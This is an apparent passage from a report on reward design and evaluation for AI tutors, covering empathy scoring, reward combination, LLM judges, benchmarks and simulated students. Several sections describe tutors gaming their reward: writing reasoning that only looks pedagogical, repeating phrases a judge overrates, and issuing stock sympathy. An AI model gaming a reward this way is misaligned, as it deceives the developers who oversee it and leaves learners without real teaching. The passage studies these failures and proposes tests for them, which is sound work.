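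Learners may also become attached to a tutor that is always patient and never busy. Some attachment could be useful, since students who feel connected to a teacher tend to be more motivated. The danger is that the tutor replaces people. In a 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. They chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The results also may not apply to schoolchildren using a tutor. A school could monitor the risk by asking whether pupils still take problems to teachers and friends, and by counting how many open the tutor mainly to talk about themselves. Any reward based on time spent or return visits would increase the risk.

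### If the tutor feels nothing

Whether an AI system can show empathy or only simulate it depends partly on what empathy is. A system that feels nothing can't have empathy if empathy requires sharing another person's feeling, but it might if empathy means recognising the feeling and responding well.

The psychologist Anat Perry argued in 2023 that people value empathy partly because the person offering it has chosen to give up limited time and energy, whereas a machine gives up nothing. Michael Inzlicht, Paul Bloom and colleagues argued in 2024 that people can benefit from expressions of empathy whether or not the source feels anything, and that an AI system has the advantage of never getting tired. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues similarly suggest that teachers ration their empathy because it is exhausting, especially after they have seen the same mistake hundreds of times.

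This dispute matters less than it seems to for most educational objectives, because a tutor can judge a pupil's frustration correctly, or teach her to understand others, regardless of what it feels. It matters more when the tutor expresses empathy, because pupils who doubt that a machine can care may get less from its kind words. Hiding that the tutor is an AI might make the words more effective, but it would deceive the pupils. The tutor should also avoid claims such as "I was worried about you", which may be false and which encourage attachment. It can instead say that four failed attempts would discourage most people, which is true whether or not the tutor has feelings.

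### A score for acknowledgement and a task

A developer can reward empathy without giving credit for sympathy alone. Suppose a pupil has to take 20 per cent off a price of £45. She subtracts 20, gets £25 and enters it four times. Then she writes, "It keeps saying I'm wrong. I'm useless at percentages."

The judge first applies a gate, which a reply fails if it says something false, praises the wrong answer or gives away the solution. A reply that passes gets 1 for the task if it sets a next step that addresses her mistake and leaves her the thinking, and otherwise 0. It gets 1 for acknowledgement if it recognises a feeling that her words support, and otherwise 0. The score for a reply that passes the gate is

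task × (1 + acknowledgement) / 2.

| Tutor's reply | Gate | Acknowledgement | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry. Getting stuck like this is really discouraging." | Pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Great answer, you've nearly got it! Try again." | Fail | – | – | 0 |
| "How annoying. 20 per cent of 45 is 9, so it's £36." | Fail | – | – | 0 |
| "What is 10 per cent of £45?" | Pass | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
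| "Four tries would discourage anyone. You were right to subtract something. What is 10 per cent of £45?" | Pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a pupil shows no sign of emotion, the tutor earns the acknowledgement point by not mentioning feelings and loses it by inventing one. Without this rule, training would teach the tutor to find distress where there is none. The value of 0.5 for a good task without acknowledgement is a judgement, and a teacher of very anxious pupils might set it lower.

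Training could still produce a tutor that opens every reply to an unhappy pupil with the same stock phrase. To check for this, a developer can randomly swap the acknowledgements between conversations with unhappy pupils and have the judge score the conversations again. If the scores hardly fall, the judge is rewarding generic sympathy. To check the task point, the developer can have the pupil try another discount problem on her own after the conversation.

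## Combining several values in one objective

A developer can score each value separately, but reinforcement learning needs one number for each conversation, and a school choosing a tutor has to make one decision. The method of combining the scores determines how much of one value a tutor may give up to gain more of another.

Suppose a developer scores three tutors on emotional support, from 0 to 1, and on normalised learning gain, which also has a maximum of 1.

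| Tutor | Gain | Support | Hands over solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | No |
| B | 0.22 | 0.90 | No |
| C | 0.28 | 0.95 | Yes |

### Ways to combine the scores

The simplest method is a weighted sum, here gain + w × support. This lets the tutor trade one value for the other at a fixed rate. If w is 0.1, an extra 0.10 of support makes up for a loss of 0.01 in gain, however much support the tutor already gives.

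B overtakes A when 0.70w exceeds 0.08, or when w is above about 0.114. C overtakes A when w is above about 0.027, and it beats B at every weight because it scores higher on both measures. So C, the tutor that gives away the answers, has the highest sum unless support is given almost no weight.

A weighted sum can also fail to select a good compromise. Some teachers would prefer a hypothetical tutor D, with a gain of 0.25 and support of 0.50, to both A and B. But no weight puts D first, because either A or B always has a higher total.

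A gate on solution handover rules out C at any weight. Gates suit faults that no other strength can make up for, and Macina and colleagues used them for handover and mathematical errors. The developer must also decide whether the gate applies to the tutor or to each conversation. Suppose C hands over the solution in one conversation in ten, its other conversations are typical, and the gate sets only the scores of the handover conversations to zero. When w is 0.2, C still scores higher than B, with an average of 0.42 against 0.40.

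A developer can instead set a minimum for each value, such as 0.5 for support, and choose the tutor with the highest gain among those that meet every minimum. This makes sense if too little support is unacceptable and anything above the minimum is a bonus. However, a tutor whose true score is close to the minimum will pass or fail largely by luck. Some pupils may also get almost no support even when the average is 0.5.

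Under strict priority, the developer ranks tutors on one value and uses the next only to break ties. If gain comes first, no amount of support can make up for a loss of gain. Measured scores rarely tie exactly, so support would rarely affect the ranking. For example, A would beat C by 0.02 of gain despite giving far less support. Treating small differences as ties makes the rule more sensible, but someone has to decide what counts as small.

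Finally, the developer can offer separate tutors, or one tutor with several settings, and let teachers choose. People who know the class then decide how to balance the values. This works only if teachers have time to compare the options and the descriptions are accurate.

| Method | Choice from all three | Choice without C |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.02 | A | A |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.05 | C | A |
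| Weighted sum, w = 0.2 | C | B |
| Support of at least 0.5, then highest gain | C | B |
| Gain first, support only to break ties | A | A |
| Support first, gain only to break ties | C | B |
| Separate settings | Offer A and C | Offer A and B |

### Scale and noise

The effect of a weight depends on the scales of the scores. If the developer marked support out of 100 instead of 1, B would overtake A at a weight of 0.00114. Equal weights of 1 aren't neutral either, because the three gains differ by at most 0.08 and the support scores by up to 0.75, so differences in support almost entirely determine the ranking.

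Measurement error makes the thresholds less certain. If each gain has a standard error of 0.02, the 95 per cent confidence interval for A's lead over B runs from about 0.02 to 0.14. The weight at which B overtakes A could then be between about 0.04 and 0.19, even if the support scores are exact. A's lead over C could easily be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning programs usually normalise the rewards for a group of conversations about the same problem by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This can erase useful differences. Suppose a judge scores a group of two conversations on two pass-or-fail tests, worth one point each, and the first conversation fails both. The totals are 0 and 1 if the second conversation passes one test, and 0 and 2 if it passes both. After normalisation, both pairs become −0.71 and 0.71, so passing two tests earns no more than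 passing one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this reward collapse.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them. The conversation that passes one test then gets 0.71 and the one that passes both gets 1.41. Separate normalisation also stops a value from dominating just because its scores vary more, but it magnifies trivial differences. If eight conversations are almost equally encouraging, the small gaps between them count as much as large gaps in accuracy.

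### PEARL's eight rewards

Chang and colleagues combined several of these methods in PEARL, their mathematics tutor. A judge reads each finished conversation, along with the correct solution and a record of what the simulated student knows, and scores eight dimensions:

- Accuracy: the tutor's explanations, calculations and feedback are correct.
- Withholding the answer: the tutor does not reveal the answer or the decisive step too early.
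- Completeness: the tutor covers the necessary steps and deals with the student's mistakes.
- Cognitive load: messages are clear, relevant and not too long.
- Socratic guidance: the tutor's questions leave the student to do most of the solving.
- Metacognition: the student has to explain and check their own reasoning.
- Adaptivity: the tutor changes its approach when the student is stuck.
- Emotional support: the tutor is encouraging and treats mistakes as chances to learn.

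The training program turns the judge's marks into one number in four steps.

1. If the tutoring is incomplete, every mark becomes zero.
2. The program averages the marks within each dimension and rounds the result to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Scores of 0.91 and 0.94 both become 0.9, which removes some of the trivial differences that normalisation would magnify.
3. It deducts a little for each turn beyond the shortest completed conversation in the group. A score of 0.9 falls to about 0.88 after ten extra turns and can never fall below 0.8, where its band begins.
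4. It normalises each dimension across eight conversations with the same starting student, then averages the eight results with equal weights.

Even a small deduction for length counts fully when all eight conversations fall in the same band, because length is then the only thing separating their scores, and normalisation scales that difference up.

Chang and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The judge that supplied the reward also gave the scores (out of 100) in this table.

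| Version | Withholding the answer | Socratic guidance | Average of all eight | Rounds per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.9 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| With separate normalisation | 84.7 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 16.4 |
| With rounding | 84.7 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 15.0 |
| With the deduction for length | 89.3 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 6.9 |

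Reinforcement learning without separate normalisation improved the scores on most dimensions, but not on withholding the answer. That score rose by more than ten points once the program normalised each dimension separately. This would be expected if the other rewards had outweighed the one for withholding the answer, though the paper gives only one result per version.

The deduction for length made conversations less than half as long but lowered guidance and adaptivity. Chang and colleagues say that the final version has the best overall balance, but this judgment depends on the equal weights. If guidance and adaptivity counted double, the version without the deduction would score slightly higher.

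With equal weights, each value's share of the total also depends on how the designers divide up the values. Chang and colleagues group their dimensions under three broader aims (correctness, the teaching process and emotional support). Emotional support has an eighth of the total weight, but it would have had a third if they had weighted the three aims equally. Good marks on other dimensions can also compensate for a mathematical error, because accuracy is not a minimum requirement.

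PEARL averaged 84.2 when scored by a judge that was not used in training, compared with 69.1 for the model it started from, 85.7 for GPT-5.1 and 90.4 for Gemini 3 Flash. In blind comparisons of conversations, teachers preferred PEARL to its starting model 66 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, but to GPT-5.1 only 43 per cent of the time. The training improved the tutor's conduct, but no human learners took part.

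### Giving more weight to the weakest value

The weights can also change during training. In *EduAlign*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to give helpful, personalised and creative educational answers. Their method gives more credit for improving whichever value is furthest from a perfect score. At the start of training, helpfulness averaged about 4.06 out of 5 and creativity 2.75, so a small improvement in creativity earned about 2.4 times as much credit as the same improvement in helpfulness. The method also reduces the credit by up to half when an answer does well on some values and badly on others.

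Experts rated the answers to 200 questions. For the smaller of the two models, the average rating was 4.40 with this method, 4.31 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.25 with separate normalisation. The differences are small, and Song and colleagues do not claim that they are statistically significant. But separate normalisation gave no advantage here, so its benefit in PEARL may not carry over to other sets of rewards.

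Giving more weight to the value with the lowest score makes sense if a perfect score on every value is desirable. A perfect score for creativity is probably not desirable in a lesson on times tables, where a low score may just reflect what the teacher wants.

### Rewarding the tutor's private reasoning

Many language models write out private reasoning before they reply. Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, added a reward for this reasoning to a version of the scheme used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. Their formula is

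s − 0.75(1 − a) + 0.3(t − 0.6),

where s is the student's success rate after the dialogue and a is 1 if judges accept the tutor's visible conduct and 0 otherwise. The new term, t, is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning. It rewards reasoning that considers the student's level and likely misconceptions, plans a strategy, connects concepts, and aims at understanding rather than just a solution.

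Subtracting 0.6 doesn't affect training, because the program compares conversations with one another and the same amount comes off each. The 0.3 matters a lot, because it makes going from the worst reasoning score to the best worth as much as 2.4 more right answers in the student's eight attempts.

The researchers trained tutors with two prompts. One was general, and the other followed the mathematician George Pólya's four steps for solving a problem: understand it, make a plan, carry it out and look back.

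| Prompt | Reasoning rewarded | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Solution revealed | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No | 28.1 | 18.0% | 73.0% |
| General | Yes | 28.4 | 18.2% | 76.4% |
| Pólya | No | 27.5 | 21.4% | 76.6% |
| Pólya | Yes | 29.4 | 17.2% | 77.6% |

The reward for reasoning seems to have helped a little, mostly with Pólya's steps. But the students were all simulated, and there were only 500 test problems. If each problem counts as one observation, even the fall from 21.4 to 17.2 per cent could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also report that letting the tutor reason raised the students' improvement by 134 per cent, but that figure compares two different underlying models, so it doesn't show the effect of reasoning alone.

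A tutor can earn this reward by writing reasoning that only looks pedagogical. For example, it might write, "The student may have a misconception about negative numbers, so I should scaffold this step," and then send the reply it would have sent anyway. When scoring the reasoning, the judge is not told to check whether the reply follows the plan. A developer could test for this by changing the diagnosis in the reasoning, say from a sign error to a misread question, and seeing whether the reply changes. If it usually doesn't, the tutor is being rewarded for reasoning that has little effect on its replies. Training on the reasoning also makes it less reliable for developers trying to find out why a tutor behaved badly.

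### Values that show at different speeds

A judge can check a tutor's accuracy as soon as it replies. Confirming mastery takes weeks, because the learner has to retain the skill, and lasting curiosity or independence may take months to appear. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the tutor after each batch of conversations, so the reward can include only effects that have appeared by then. If early hints raise success today but make learners less willing to start a problem alone next term, training will strengthen the tutor's habit of giving them, because the reward includes only the first effect.

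Waiting for the slow measures is rarely practical. If a change to the tutor raised curiosity by 0.05 SD after a term, a trial would need about 6,300 learners in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. By the time the trial ended, the developer might have replaced the underlying model. Giving curiosity a larger weight doesn't make the effect easier to detect, because the weight multiplies the noise as well as the signal.

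Even when a late outcome is available, it is hard to tell which of the tutor's turns caused it. This is the credit assignment problem. One solution is to score each turn separately, for instance by how likely the student is to answer the next question correctly, but such scores are easy to game.

Adak and colleagues describe methods that keep the final outcome as the target and estimate each turn's contribution by simulating how the conversation might continue. For example, a program could run eight continuations from just before the tutor's third message and eight from just after it. If the student passes the final test in three of the first eight and four of the second eight, the message gets a credit of 0.125. But with eight continuations on each side, the standard error is about 0.25, which is larger than the credit. More continuations would reduce the error but require more computation.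 The method also needs a simulated student, because a real student can't repeat the conversation from the same point without remembering the earlier attempts.

Developers can choose between frequent proxies and rare outcomes separately for each value. Scoring accuracy turn by turn loses little, because a false statement is wrong when the tutor makes it. Independence is harder to score this way, because a turn that looks unhelpful may teach the pupil to manage alone. A developer might train on a quick proxy for independence, such as whether pupils make an attempt before asking for help, and then use an end-of-term test to decide which version to release. If the proxy and the test disagree, the proxy needs to change.

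Another approach, also used in the Taipei trial, is to have different programs make decisions on different time scales. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) describes a tutor in which a small program trained by reinforcement learning chooses the next topic from a map of prerequisites, while a language model conducts the dialogue. The tutor did better than leading language models working alone, which mainly struggled to handle sequencing, dialogue and assessment together over a long period. The results come from simulated students and maps of at most 20 topics. Even with the work split this way, designers still need a good measure to use as the reward for the program that chooses topics.

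### Who sets the weights

Developers set the weights if nobody else does. Chang and colleagues weighted their eight dimensions equally, and Lee and colleagues chose weights of 0.75 and 0.3. Neither paper describes asking teachers how they would trade one value against another. Developers have to choose some weights to run an experiment, but a school that buys the tutor also gets the weights they chose.

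Teachers are well placed to set weights for their own classes, and different learners may need different weights. Chang and colleagues note that their formula allows the weights to depend on the student's state, although they did not use this option. A school or government may reasonably fix some limits for everyone, such as a gate on false statements, and let teachers decide how much to slow a lesson to make room for encouragement. Pupils and parents should have a say too, especially about emotional support, but a pupil who wants quick answers could choose weights that leave her less prepared for an exam.

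Few teachers could say whether support deserves a weight of 0.05 or 0.2. It is easier to show them sample lessons and results from tutors A and B and ask which tutor they would use. A teacher who chooses B implicitly gives support a weight above 0.114. Repeating the question with different gains narrows the range of possible weights.

Suppose six of ten teachers have a weight of about 0.03 and four have a weight of 0.20. The average is just under 0.10, which selects A but matches no teacher's weight. Reporting only the average would hide the fact that four teachers wanted B. The developer can instead publish the split and offer both settings. If the school can afford only one tutor, it can hold a vote so that the minority at least knows it was outvoted.

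Merging ratings can hide disagreement in the same way. To check their scoring model, Song and colleagues had ten experts rate each answer and used the most common rating as the reference. If six experts give an answer 4 and four give it 1, the most common rating is 4 and the average is 2.8, and neither number shows the split. Keeping every rating would preserve that information with almost no extra effort.

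Developers should also ask separately whether a reply is supportive and how much support matters. Teachers who disagree about whether a reply is supportive may need a clearer rubric or more examples. If they disagree only about how much support matters, a clearer rubric won't help, and they may need different settings.

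## Checking the measures with judges, simulated students and usage logs

A trial with real learners takes months, and a developer may produce a new version of a tutor every week, so faster checks are also needed. A judge can score transcripts, a simulated student can take the lesson, and usage logs record what real learners do. Adak and colleagues rank the claims that evidence can support, from "this component works" through "the teaching is good" and "behaviour changes" to "people learn" and "the learning lasts or transfers". A judge's scores can support a claim about the quality of the teaching, and logs can support one about behaviour, but none of the three checks can show that people learn.

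### Benchmarks for tutors

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so that developers can compare tutors on the same terms. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, set seven tasks. The tutor has to:

- solve a problem
- break it into guiding questions
- say whether a student's solution is correct
- find the first wrong step
- reach the right answer after a student has proposed a wrong one
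- write the next reply to a student
- write that reply again with a prompt that lists good teaching behaviours.

A program marks the first five against reference answers. For the written replies, the researchers trained a small model to score teaching quality and counted how often the tutor's reply scored higher than a human teacher's.

Skill at mathematics was a poor predictor of skill at teaching. Qwen2.5-Math solved 88 per cent of the problems, but the scorer preferred its replies to the teacher's only 6 per cent of the time. Google's LearnLM-1.5-Pro solved 94 per cent, and its replies were preferred 64 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's preference rate rose from 50 to 82 per cent when its prompt listed the desired behaviours, but this gain is open to the same doubt as Claude Opus 4.8's gain when its prompt included the rubric.

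The researchers tested the scorer on 482 pairs of replies, each a novice tutor's reply and an expert's rewrite of it. The scorer picked the expert's version 84 per cent of the time, while general-purpose models prompted as judges did so less than 70 per cent of the time. The result is useful, but experts also tend to write longer replies. In a sample from the same source, their replies averaged 75 characters and the novices' averaged 45. Anyone using such a scorer should compare it with a rule that picks the longer reply.

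In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) study a narrower case, the tutor's reply to a student who has just made a mistake. They ask eight questions about the reply: whether it recognises the mistake, locates it, reveals the answer, gives correct guidance, makes the next step clear, fits what the student has said, encourages the student and sounds human. Four annotators with computer science degrees labelled 1,596 replies, and when two of them labelled the same replies, they agreed well (a kappa of 0.71). The separate labels show differences that a single score would hide. For example, GPT-4 recognised 94 per cent of the mistakes but revealed the answer about 47 per cent of the time.

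The two benchmarks are not independent tests of a tutor. Both draw on the same two collections of mathematics dialogues, and MathTutorBench's scorer was trained partly on labels that Maurya and colleagues collected.

### How far judges agree with people

In 2025 more than 50 teams competed to reproduce human labels of this kind automatically. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on 1,547 replies, which annotators had labelled "yes", "to some extent" or "no" on four questions. The table compares the best accuracy with that of a program that always gives the most common label. It also gives the best macro F1. The F1 for each label combines how often a program is right when it uses that label with how many of the label's cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the three labels equally, so a program that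 always answers "yes" scores badly.

| Question about the reply | Most common label, accuracy | Best accuracy | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it recognise the mistake? | 73.6% | 88.0% | 71.8 |
| Does it locate the mistake? | 58.1% | 76.8% | 59.8 |
| Does it give good guidance? | 53.1% | 70.5% | 58.3 |
| Is the next step clear? | 49.2% | 75.6% | 70.9 |

Guidance was the hardest of the four to judge, and it is probably the closest to what teachers mean by teaching. Much of the difficulty came from the middle label, "to some extent". When the organisers merged it with "yes", the best F1 for guidance rose to 78.6, so an automatic judge is safer for a pass-or-fail decision than for a fine scale.

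Some disagreements may be the annotators' fault. The dialogue that most teams got wrong was about sharing 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies among seven people. The student correctly worked out 6, 9 and 3, then doubted the answer because the three numbers differ. GPT-4 told the student that the answer was correct and explained the wording of the question. The annotators marked this reply "no" on all four questions. A human tutor said the answer should be 18, and the annotators gave that reply a "yes" for locating the mistake.

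Maurya and colleagues also tried two small models as judges and concluded that they were unreliable, because their scores mostly correlated negatively with the human labels. But guessing would produce correlations near zero, and some of these were as low as −0.8, so a scale may have been reversed. The prompt asked for a 1 for yes and a 3 for no. The models may have given higher numbers for a stronger yes, as on most rating scales, or the researchers may have coded the human labels in the opposite direction. Reading twenty judgements by hand would usually expose such a reversal.

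More recent judges do better, though still unevenly. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with mathematics tutoring experience scored tutoring replies. A model's scores had rank correlations with theirs of 0.79 for caring, 0.54 for usefulness and 0.53 for sounding human. The correlation for caring is much higher than the weak agreement on empathy that Pal Chowdhury and colleagues found, so results for one judge and rubric evidently don't carry over to another.

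A little evidence comes from outside mathematics. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) describes a judge that compared answers with an expert's and marked them from 0 to 5. It gave exactly the expert's mark 55 per cent of the time and came within one point 92 per cent of the time. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) reports an average F1 above 73 per cent for a judge of Socratic tutoring. After reviewing the human labels, the researchers put its accuracy at 80 per cent or more, but such a review can favour the judge if the reviewers know the judge's answers.

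A judge ranks tutors more accurately when the tutors differ widely in quality. In *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (2026), experts and model judges compared 24 pairs of dialogues from two tutors. On a five-point scale for scaffolding and guidance, the experts put the better tutor 1.99 points ahead and the models put it 1.84 points ahead. A difference this large is easy to detect. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) reports a contest between systems that make teaching videos. The judge identified the weak entries but ranked the ten strongest differently from the public (a correlation of −0.17, though with only ten systems the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5). The public ranked the judge's two favourites eighth and tenth. The judge gave the best systems nearly identical scores, so tiny differences decided their order.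 Its scores were stable when the researchers repeated the scoring, so a judge's consistency is not evidence that it agrees with people.

A developer can therefore use a checked judge to throw out bad versions of a tutor. Choosing between two good ones still takes people.

### Judges related to the tutor

Judges tend to favour text that they wrote themselves. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises research that links this to how familiar the text is to the judge, so the bias can extend to text by other models. Removing the tutor's name does not help much, because tutors have recognisable styles. In the 2025 competition, the best program identified which of nine tutors had written a reply with a macro F1 of 97. (Several of the leading programs exploited the fact that each tutor appeared only once per dialogue, but across all entries the average accuracy was still between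 61 and 80 per cent, depending on the tutor.)

A judge's errors are more dangerous when the judge also supplies the training reward. Suppose it gives credit whenever a tutor asks "What do you notice?", even when there is nothing to notice. Training makes the tutor ask this more often, and its score rises. If the developer then uses a newer model from the same company as a second judge, that model may have the same weakness and appear to confirm the gain.

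Whether the training and test data are related matters as much as whether the models are. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) built KMP-Bench, a benchmark for school mathematics, and found that leading models did well on tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply teaching principles. Models they trained on a companion dataset improved substantially on the benchmark. The improvement may be real, but the same team built both the dataset and the benchmark, and a second team with different ideas about teaching might not find it.

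Some judges are stricter than others, so a lower score from an outside judge does not prove that training exploited the judge it used. PEARL scored lower with an outside judge than with its training judge, but its improvement over its starting model was larger with the outside judge (15.1 points compared with 11.4). Developers should therefore compare improvements rather than absolute scores. Using several judges also helps, because a panel of small models from different families can match human ratings better than one large model.

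### Three tests of a simulated student

Adak and colleagues distinguish three kinds of realism in a simulated student. Take a pupil who thinks that 1/2 plus 1/3 is 2/5.

- **Errors.** The simulated pupil should also add the tops and the bottoms to get 2/5, not produce a random wrong fraction.
- **Ability.** If real pupils like her solve three in ten such problems alone, the simulated pupil should too.
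- **Response to help.** If 70 per cent of real pupils succeed after a worked example and 50 per cent after a guiding question, the simulated pupil should show a similar difference.

When simulated pupils are used to train a tutor, their response to different kinds of help matters most, because the tutor learns from differences in reward. If real pupils succeed 60 per cent of the time on average, a simulated pupil who succeeds 85 per cent of the time after a worked example and 65 per cent after a question is too able, but the tutor would still learn which kind of help works better. It couldn't learn this from a simulated pupil who succeeds 60 per cent of the time after either, even though that pupil's average is right. EDUARDO came close to this second case, because its simulated student gained about as much from copying an answer as from building it.

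It is also the hardest of the three to test, because a real pupil gets only one kind of help at any moment. Researchers would have to randomly assign many pupils different kinds of help, then run the simulation in the same situations.

### Real and simulated students compared

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school students with mathematics. At each point in 382 test dialogues, a model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with the student's real message. The table shows three of their seven measures. The first is whether the two messages had the same purpose, such as answering or asking for information. The error column covers only the points where the real student made an error.

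| Simulated student | Same kind of message | Both right or both wrong | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini with time to reason | 58% | 59% | 1% |
| Small model trained on real dialogues | 66% | 56% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the real student's behaviour | 51% | 68% | 19% |

The plain prompt was nearly the same as the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave the simulated student they used to train their tutor, although their model was different. It reproduced about 2 per cent of errors. Even a summary of how the student behaved in the same dialogue raised this only to 19 per cent.

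Prompted models seem to do well at matching students' right and wrong answers only because both the models and the real students were usually right. The models were right more often than the students, and their messages were too long and too neat. Real messages averaged 4.1 words, while those from one of the prompted versions averaged 10.9. The best of the trained models wrote messages that were too short, averaging 2.3 words, and its writing varied little from student to student.

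Three people with experience of teaching mathematics checked a sample and broadly agreed with the automatic scores. However, matching the exact error is a strict test, because a real student might make a different mistake if given the same question again. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what a perfect simulation would score. For training a tutor, a realistic mixture of errors matters more than the right error at the right moment. The study also can't show how realistically the models respond to different kinds of help, because each dialogue contains only the help the tutor gave.

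### StudentSim

In StudentSim, Yang and colleagues first train a small model on pooled records from 100 or 200 people in a subject, so that it learns common mistakes, and then adapt copies of it to 60 individuals. They score each copy on fidelity (how closely it reproduces the person's answers) and responsiveness (how well it reaches the correct answer after a tutor's guidance). Both scores run from 0 to 1.

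| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The gains in fidelity are small except in chess, where an existing program for predicting human moves already reached 0.45.

Responsiveness is a questionable measure of realism because it compares the simulated learner with the right answer, not with what real learners did after the same help. A score of 1 would describe a learner who benefits from every explanation immediately, which few real learners do. Real mathematics students might correct themselves after 50 per cent of explanations, in which case GPT-5.4 would be the more realistic of the two. Yang and colleagues rightly argue that a tutor can't learn anything from a simulated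 student who ignores guidance, but it also can't learn from one who succeeds whatever the tutor says.

Chess players rated the tutor trained with StudentSim higher, and not only for accuracy. They gave its guidance 3.31 out of 5, compared with 2.99 for the tutor before reinforcement learning and 3.08 for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. For suiting a particular student, the scores were 3.93, 2.80 and 2.42, in the same order. But the StudentSim tutor's reward included a score for teaching style, and the raters had in mind a student who likes Socratic questions, so the largest gain came where the reward and the test were most alike. The tutor also trained with the pooled model, not the individual copies, so its higher ratings don't show that imitating individuals helps. Only eight people gave ratings.

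### How a simulated student flatters the tutor

Adak and colleagues warn that the common errors in a simulation favour the tutor, either by making the student easier to teach or by rewarding whatever the simulation happens to respond to. These errors therefore don't simply average out, but each kind is fairly easy to test for.

| Hazard | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Feigned confusion | The student says "I'm lost" because its prompt says so, then recovers after any reply | Send an irrelevant hint; the confusion should remain |
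| Hidden competence | The model can already solve the problem and only plays a weak student | Give it new problems without tutoring and compare its results with real students' |
| Learning too easily | One hint removes a misconception that lasts for weeks in real students | Replay help that real students got and compare how many succeed |
| Shared biases | The student and the judge respond to the same phrases | Replace either with a model from another family and see whether the ranking of tutors changes |

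A simulated student's hidden competence is particularly hard to fix because telling the model more firmly to make mistakes can produce feigned confusion instead. Using a less capable model may not solve the problem either, since its mistakes may be unlike a child's.

### What usage logs add

Logs come from real learners, which removes these hazards but brings others. The most ambitious plan for using them is the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which OpenAI announced in March 2026. It has five parts:

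- System instructions change how ChatGPT teaches.
- Classifiers find "learning moments" in conversations stripped of identifying details, and label features such as engagement and the correction of errors.
- Quality graders score whether the learner achieved her aim and whether the conversation followed good teaching principles.
- Longitudinal graders follow the same learner's conversations over time.
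- Standard tests from third parties measure abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after a period of use.

OpenAI says the suite can track five capacities: autonomous motivation (how far the learner, rather than the model, directs her studies), productive engagement, task persistence, metacognition, and recall of material from earlier conversations. Recall is the easiest measure to defend because a program can compare what the learner remembers with what she studied. Graders have to judge the other four from transcripts, so they need the same checks as any other judge. Transcripts also leave out work done elsewhere, so a student who plans her revision on paper will appear to have no plan.

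Logs can mislead when students stop using the tutor. Suppose 50 students have a persistence score of 0.7 and another 50 have 0.3, for an average of 0.5. If 30 of the less persistent students stop using the tutor by December, the average among those who remain is 0.59, although nobody has become more persistent. Tracking individual students instead of class averages avoids this error.

OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative to validate the suite. The work includes a randomised trial, and the Estonian study of nearly 20,000 students was to run for several months. The March announcement gives no results for the suite. A trial can show whether access to ChatGPT changes a persistence score, but not whether the score measures persistence. To test that, the researchers would need to compare the score with outside evidence of persistence. They would also need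 to look at the size of any correlation, because with 20,000 students even a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant.

An obvious objection is that OpenAI is defining the measures for its own product. It chooses which behaviours count as productive, builds the graders and runs the service that produces the data. It also plans to use the outcomes to improve its models, so the measures may become targets.

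OpenAI's suite includes tests that others have validated, and it can also use exam scores and classroom observations from schools. OpenAI is working with outside universities, lets education systems define success for themselves, and intends to release the suite publicly. It has also published a trial of ChatGPT's study mode that found a clear gain in only one of two subjects. These are real safeguards, but they protect some parts of the suite more than others. A third-party memory test, for example, can't show whether the engagement grader works. OpenAI also doesn't say in its announcement whether the university partners can publish unfavourable findings without its approval. Until outsiders can run the graders on their own transcripts, schools should give more weight to the external tests and exam results than to the graders' scores.

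### A protocol before the trial

A developer can combine these checks into a protocol that takes days rather than months.

1. **Set aside a judge.** Before training starts, choose a judge from a different model family and keep it out of both training and the choice between versions. Have teachers label 200 dialogues to see how often it agrees with them on each value. If it agrees on 80 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 86. After training, use this judge's scores as an audit test of the gain under the training judge.

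2. **Set aside a simulated student.** It should also come from another family, and preferably from training on real dialogues. Run the old tutor, the new tutor and a "tutor" that says only "go on". If the new tutor beats the other two with its training student but not with this one, it has probably learned that student's quirks.

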